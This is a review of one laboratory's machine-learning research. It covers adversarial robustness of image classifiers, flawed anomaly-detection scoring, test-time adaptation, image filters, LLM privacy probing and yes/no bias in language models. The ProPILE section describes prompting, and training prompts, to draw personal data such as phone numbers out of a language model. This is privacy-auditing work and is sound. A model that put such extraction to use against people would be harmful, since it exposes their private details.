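In an invented example with λ = 1, the network gives images of cats an average probability of 0.40 of being cats, 0.30 of being dogs and 0.02 of being trucks. Images of dogs average 0.50 for their own class, and images of trucks average 0.80. Each class starts with a weight of 1. The cat class gains 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 from the dog class and 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 from the truck class. Counting only those two transfers, the weights become 1.166 for cats, 0.85 for dogs and 0.984 for trucks. The weight multiplies both the clean loss and the limit ε, so a limit of 8 becomes 9.3 for cats and 6.8 for dogs.

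| Dataset | Average robust accuracy, TRADES → DAFA | Worst class, TRADES → DAFA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.8% → 49.1% | 21.3% → 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% → 25.1% | 1.3% → 2.3% |
| STL-10 | 31.4% → 30.0% | 7.7% → 10.7% |

All these figures come from tests against adaptive auto attack. On CIFAR-10, DAFA had the best worst-class result of the five fairness methods compared, and it lost much less average accuracy than the runner-up. The gain on CIFAR-100 is one more correct image in a hundred, and attacks on the worst class would still succeed almost every time.

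### Images that are better left half-learned

Individual training images can also make a network less robust. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by how often a network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

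The researchers concluded that under adversarial training a network can only memorise the hard images. It could resist attacks on up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, but on none when they were left out. This contrast is partly due to the selection, because an image counts as hard when networks get it wrong. Another experiment, which trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 easiest images, is more convincing. With ordinary training, the hard images produced 77.6% clean accuracy, about the same as the easy ones. With adversarial training, they produced 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easy images.

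Their theory assumes that a hard image has no robust feature, only weak ones and a "memorisation" feature that is dependable in training but useless against attacks on new images. Adversarial training on *m* normal and *n* hard images weights the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio *m* to *n*. Each added hard image therefore shifts weight towards the memorisation feature and lowers robust accuracy. The proof depends heavily on the assumption, so the main evidence is experimental. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, independently blamed hard images for the same overfitting and proved related results for linear and more general models.

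Deleting images wastes data, and the right number to delete varies with the dataset and the attack limit. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues instead softened each label according to the image's difficulty. If the hardest image keeps 60% of its label, one of medium difficulty keeps 80% and the easiest keeps all of it. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy against adaptive auto attack from 51.8% to 54.0%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Spreading the same total softening evenly across all images gave only 52.0%, so the benefit comes from concentrating it on the hard ones.

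In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, outside researchers Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) augmented hard examples instead of softening their labels. They reported gains on CIFAR-10 of 2.1 points in average robustness and 4.5 points in worst-class robustness. The hard-examples paper's main results are averages. If many of the hardest images are cats, softening their labels could widen the robustness gap between classes that DAFA was designed to narrow. Worst-class figures would be needed to check this.

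### Which gains survive a stronger attack

Several of these methods soften labels, which can cause gradient masking by flattening the loss around each image. One check for this is to compare a method's gain under PGD with its gain under the strongest attack reported. The table shows these gains in percentage points over each method's own baseline, except for AdvRush, which is compared with RobNet-free.

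| Method | Gain under PGD | Gain under the strongest attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Mixup, CIFAR-10 | 11.9 | 6.3 (CW) |
| Unrelated images, CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 1.7 (AutoAttack) |
| Unrelated images, ImageNet subset | 10.3 | 5.5 (AutoAttack) |
| AdvRush, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.5 (AutoAttack) |
| Softening by difficulty, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 2.2 (adaptive auto attack) |
| Softening by difficulty, another dataset in the paper | 23.7 | 6.8 (adaptive auto attack) |

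The last row shows most clearly how PGD can overstate robustness. That network's robust accuracy was 76.5% under PGD but 42.0% under the stronger attack. The method did help, but the gain measured with PGD was more than three times the gain measured with the stronger attack. The gains from AdvRush and from difficulty-based softening on CIFAR-10 are small and appear sound.

Vertex Mixup is the most doubtful case. The paper's main results do not include AutoAttack, which came out the same month. In the paper's tests, adversarial examples made on other networks did less damage than direct attacks. This is a good sign, since gradient masking often produces the opposite pattern, but such examples are a fairly weak test.

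Their highest figures, 81.9% against 100 steps of PGD and 69.5% against CW, came from combining Vertex Mixup with another defence, Feature Scatter. With slightly different label settings, the combination's accuracy against 20 steps of PGD fell from 82.3% to 57.7%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. This sensitivity to label softness suggests that part of the apparent robustness was masking.

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), two of whom had worked on Vertex Mixup, studied this problem in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*. They found that label smoothing combined with random noise does not make a network more robust. Under the study's own measure, the performance of some false defences dropped by up to 32% compared with earlier measures. The study does not refute Vertex Mixup, which uses a different method and softens labels on images built from real attacks, but it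 is a strong reason to test Vertex Mixup with AutoAttack before relying on its 2020 figures.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), from outside the group, describes a redesigned conventional network that scored 1.5 points higher than AdvRush against AutoAttack with 1.7 times fewer parameters. Careful manual design had overtaken the automatic search within about a year. A larger network from the same work reached 61.1% on CIFAR-10, and one with 63.7% ranked only seventh on the public RobustBench leaderboard in December 2022. The hard-examples paper, published in 2025, reports at best 57.8% on CIFAR-10, against adaptive auto attack and with extra unlabelled images. The leaders have probably moved further ahead since 2022. The group's papers are therefore more useful for their findings about weak classes and hard images than for their accuracy scores.

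### From small photographs to systems in use

Mądry and colleagues called robustness against a well-defined class of attackers a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. The limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel defines such a class, but real attackers do not have to respect it. Someone who wants a false pneumonia diagnosis could crop or rotate the film, paste in a patch from another patient's film, or swap the file. All of these exceed the limit, and a network trained against changes within it may have no protection from them.

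In the benchmarks, the attacker also has the network's weights, which PGD requires but a hospital's supplier would normally keep secret. An outsider might have to rely on submitting films and watching the scores, and software that resizes or compresses each film could spoil a carefully tuned change. But a chest film can have thousands of times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph, which gives an attacker far more room to hide a change. Results on small photographs don't show which of these differences matters more.

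In the Vertex Mixup experiments, ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 8.6 points. A hospital that accepted a similar loss would misread more medical images every day to guard against an attack that might never happen. Vertex Mixup cut the loss to 2.2 points, which would make it attractive if its robustness held up under AutoAttack.

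## Tests of reliability and audits of models in use

A model can also fail without being attacked. Yoon's laboratory has tested for several such failures, but its most influential study in this area is about a scoring rule that made poor models look excellent.

### A score that random guessing could win

An anomaly detector scores each time point in a stream of readings, such as the pressures in a water plant, and flags the points that score above a threshold. Researchers usually rate it by F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged points that are anomalous and recall *R* is the share of anomalous points that it flags.

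Most researchers applied point adjustment before calculating F1. This rule, from 2018, counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. The reasoning was that a single alarm is enough to make an operator act. But a detector can easily hit a long stretch by chance. One that flags 5% of points at random will flag at least one point in a 100-point stretch with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

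Suppose 10,000 readings contain five such stretches. The random detector flags about 25 of the 500 anomalous points and 475 of the 9,500 normal ones, so its F1 is 0.05. Point adjustment raises the number of anomalous points counted as detected from 25 to about 497 without changing the number of false alarms, which lifts F1 to 0.68. If the 500 anomalous points form one long stretch, a random detector that flags 1% of points hits it 99.3% of the time. It produces about 95 false alarms, and F1 rises to about 0.91.

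In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared random scores with seven published detectors on five standard datasets. They also tried a baseline with no model, which uses the size of the readings as the anomaly score.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best detector, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 | Best detector, plain F1 | No model, plain F1 |
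|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.353 |
| NASA spacecraft (MSL) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| NASA spacecraft (SMAP) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
| Server machines (SMD) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where anomalies are rarer and last only 90 points on average.

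The last two columns show that, without point adjustment, most of the detectors did no better than the baseline with no model. Many anomalies in these datasets are sudden spikes, which anyone can find by looking for large readings. The paper's text states that one detector, GDN, beat the baseline on every dataset, but its results table shows GDN scoring 0.217 on MSL and the baseline 0.239.

Plain F1 may penalise a good detector, because labels are often coarse and a stretch marked as anomalous can include moments when the readings look normal. Siwon Kim and colleagues therefore did not recommend relying on it alone. They proposed a compromise, PA%K, which applies point adjustment only if the detector has flagged more than K% of the stretch. With K at 20, the random detector in the first example would almost never qualify for the adjustment. On the water-treatment data, F1 averaged over all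 values of K was 0.88 for a simple trained network and 0.41 for random scores. Kim and colleagues also asked researchers to report how much a new detector improves on an untrained baseline.

### What became of the remedy

Other researchers adopted PA%K fairly quickly. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) uses the area under the PA%K curve, and Choi, Yi and colleagues reported the same measure for a detector from Yoon's own group in *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024). That 2024 paper and *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still report the older point-adjusted score too.

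PA%K gives the same credit for flagging the last fifth of an anomalous stretch as for flagging the first, although an operator would much prefer the early warning. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), an industrial benchmark, counts each anomaly as one event and can require detection within a set delay. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) proposes another version of point adjustment that accounts for how quickly a detector finds each stretch.

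The best independent evidence on PA%K is favourable. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran detectors with no skill on 250 data series and counted how often they reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. With one random attempt, they did so on at most 2% of series under PA%K. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, to imitate researchers who run a method many times and report the luckiest result, the figure rose to 7% or 14%, depending on K. It rose to 98% for affiliation F1, a rival measure, and to 60% for the area under the ROC curve (the AUC used for XProtoNet).

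In 2022, Siwon Kim and colleagues suggested two extra measures that do not depend on a threshold: the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve. Only the precision-recall area performed well in Lyu's test.

Their idea of measuring against a baseline is still in use. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for luck by rescaling a score *V* against the average score of a random detector:

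adjusted *V* = (*V* − E[*V*_random]) / (*V*_max − E[*V*_random])

In the first example above, random flags scored 0.68, so a detector with an F1 of 0.84 would get (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. But researchers have not agreed on a measure. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* says it is still unclear which detectors perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

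### Detectors that meet a new normal

Detectors of this kind learn only what normal operation looks like, so a change in normal operation sets off false alarms. In *CANDI*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) used test-time adaptation to reduce these false alarms. Their method first collects the false alarms that the detector raises on data known to be normal. In use, it compares each new alarm with the collected ones in the network's internal representation. If the new alarm is very close to them, the method treats it as probably false and learns from it. The method trains only small added modules and leaves the original detector unchanged.

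HyunGi Kim and colleagues reported that their adaptation method, CANDI, increased the area under the ROC curve by up to 14% over an earlier method, while adapting on less than 2% of the test data. The 14% is a relative gain, from 0.683 to 0.780 on one server machine. On the water-treatment data, both methods scored about 0.89. The results also depend on the threshold. At the strictest setting on another machine, CANDI's F1 was 0.107, compared with 0.662 for the earlier method.

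With this method, the detector will learn to ignore a real fault that resembles an old false alarm, and there will be no labelled data to reveal the mistake.

### Confident for the wrong reason

Deciding which new inputs to learn from is also difficult for image classifiers. The usual approach is to trust confident predictions, which have low entropy. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the classes. For a two-class model, it is 0.10 when the predicted probabilities are 98% and 2%, and 0.67 when they are 60% and 40%. Many adaptation methods select images with low-entropy predictions and then adjust the model to lower that entropy further.

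*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's predictions can be wrong even when their entropy is low, meaning the model is confident. It tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. A model trained mostly on water birds over water may learn to recognise the water, and will then confidently classify a land bird over a lake as a water bird. In the worst-performing group of images, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy.

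They explained this with a linear classifier. Let **v** list the strengths of an image's features, and let *ŷ* be the predicted class, +1 or −1. Learning from the image is harmful, in the sense that it brings the average outputs for the two classes closer together, if

*ŷ* **v** · (mean **v** of class +1 − mean **v** of class −1) < 0

where the means come from the new data. In an invented example, class +1 is water birds and the features are bird shape and watery background. On average, water birds exceed land birds by 0.4 on shape but fall short by 0.2 on background, because the new photographs reverse the old pattern. The model labels two images "water bird". A clear bird with little water, **v** = (0.9, 0.2), gives 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32, so it is safe to learn from. A faint bird with plenty of water, **v** = (0.2, 0.9), gives 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, so it is harmful. The model may be equally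 confident about both.

These means are unknown when the model is in use, so Jonghyun Lee and colleagues added a second test to their method, DeYO. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and runs the classifier again. Shuffling destroys the bird's shape but leaves most of the local colour and texture. If the probability of "water bird" falls from 0.97 to 0.55, shape mattered and DeYO can use the image. If it falls only to 0.95, the background was probably enough, and DeYO skips the image. Among the images it keeps, DeYO gives more weight to those with low entropy and a large drop in probability.

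The table gives accuracy in per cent. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar distortions. Tent is the basic method of lowering entropy.

| Test | No adaptation | Tent | Best other method | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, worst group | 20.1 | 9.8 | 18.0 | 67.4 |
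| Waterbirds, worst group | 64.9 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 18.0 | 43.1 | 47.8 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-C, classes arriving unevenly | 30.6 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 43.9 |

On the two biased datasets, every method except DeYO had lower accuracy on the worst group than the model without adaptation. On ordinary corruption, using entropy alone worked nearly as well as DeYO.

DeYO's performance is somewhat less stable than its averages suggest. With classes arriving unevenly, its accuracy on images with zoom blur was 13.2%, compared with 24.9% for the unadapted model, and its accuracy on foggy images varied between runs by about 27 points. A hospital could not accept such instability in software that updates itself between patients. The shuffling test also depends on shape being the reliable clue. Some lung diseases appear on an X-ray mainly as a change in texture, which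 would survive shuffling, so DeYO might skip the X-rays it should learn from.

### Training image filters with text

A model should refuse some inputs rather than adapt to them. Two of the laboratory's papers, which dblp lists under Sangha Park (2023) and Saehyung Lee (2024), use text to train detectors for such images. The first deals with out-of-distribution images, and the second adds hateful ones. Both rely on models that place pictures and sentences in a shared space, where a description lies close to the pictures it fits. Engineers can therefore describe the images they want to keep out instead of collecting examples, which also spares people from viewing hateful material. However, they can describe only the kinds of unwanted image they think of.

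### Asking a language model for your own phone number

ProPILE, the privacy tool in Siwon Kim's thesis, is for both the public and companies that run language models. Members of the public can enter some of their own details, such as a name and an email address, and see whether a model will supply another, such as a phone number. A company has access to its model's weights, so it can also train the prompt to draw out as much personal data as possible, which brings the test closer to the worst-case leak.

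The basic measure is the probability that the model assigns to the true detail, given the others. Someone guessing the last four digits of a phone number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If a model gave the right digits a probability of 1 in 50, it would be 200 times more likely to reveal them than a random guess. A low probability is only weak reassurance, because a differently worded prompt might produce a higher one.

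*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, identifies the model tested as OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. That is very small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current chatbot would reveal. The survey also describes an attack on GPT-2 models in which about 3% of personal-data sequences leaked despite the use of differential privacy, a privacy protection. Later tools have a broader scope than ProPILE. *LLM-PBE* (2024) presents a toolkit that tests several attacks and defences, and looks for leaks from the original training data, fine-tuning data and custom prompts.

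### Steering replies and pictures

GrounDial and the work on Stable Diffusion are both meant to improve a trained generator without retraining it. GrounDial finds an everyday social rule that fits the conversation, adds it to the chatbot's prompt and favours wording that agrees with it. If someone boasts of reading a partner's messages, for example, the rule might be that people should respect each other's privacy. The choice of rule limits how good the reply can be, and people disagree about many such rules.

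Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, tends to show people in certain jobs as one sex or ethnic group. *DebFilter* (2026) attributes such biases to the combination of large training image collections and a ready-made text encoder. Eunji Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that the generator can already produce more balanced pictures. Each picture starts from random noise, and they found that the starting points that lead to under-represented groups lie close together. Their method nudges the noise towards those regions. *DebFilter* instead adjusts how the prompt influences the picture. Neither method retrains the model, so the bias remains in its weights.

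### Models that say "no" too often

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that large language models answer "no" too readily when asked to confirm an answer. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, they turned reasoning problems into yes-or-no questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" On one set of school mathematics problems, the model Mistral confirmed only 16% of the correct answers.

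They traced part of the bias to attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on earlier ones. For each head they added up, over the positions after the instruction,

(*A*_yes + *A*_no) · log(*A*_no / *A*_yes)

where *A*_yes and *A*_no are the attention paid to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction. A head that gives 0.3 to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes" adds 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44, at that position. The highest-scoring heads were largely the same across different subjects, with an overlap of 74% to 80%. Yu and colleagues then retrained the worst heads one at a time on questions whose right answer was "yes", with checks meant to stop before the model became biased towards "yes".

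The retraining worked fairly well on questions about general facts. LLaMA's accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, rose from 72.0% to 75.7%. On the mathematics problems, its recall rose from 34% to 84%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 53.7% to 54.5%. Those figures imply that it went from answering "yes" about 29% of the time to about 79%, and that it rejected only about a quarter of the wrong answers after retraining. The model could not judge the mathematics answers before or after, and the retraining mostly replaced a bias toward "no" with a bias toward "yes". The new bias could be more dangerous for someone checking a drug dose, because the model accepts more wrong answers.

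Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that much of the negative bias comes from the word "no" itself. They asked the same questions in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other a choice between two full statements. For each format, they calculated the gap in accuracy by subtracting accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" from accuracy on those whose answer was "no". Their bias score is half the difference between the two gaps. If the gap is 30 points in the yes-or-no format and 10 points in the other, the score is 0.10.

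The bias was strongest when the model lacked the information needed to answer, with a positive score in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying relevant text or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced the bias, while asking the model to reason step by step usually made it worse. But when the model Qwen had the information and had correctly answered "no", allowing "I don't know" made it switch to that answer about 60% of the time. Offering two statements to choose from is a simpler precaution that any user can take.

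### How old the tested models are

By December 2026, every language model named in these studies was more than two years old. The closest to a large commercial chatbot was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Song and colleagues tested. Their other models, and those that Yu and colleagues retrained, had 7 to 8 billion weights, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues used standard research classifiers, and the seven anomaly detectors in the 2022 audit date from 2018 to 2021.

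Some findings date faster than others. The flaw in point adjustment is arithmetic and applies to any detector. The bias towards "no" may have faded as models improved, but GPT-4o was more biased than the much smaller Mistral, so size alone did not remove it.
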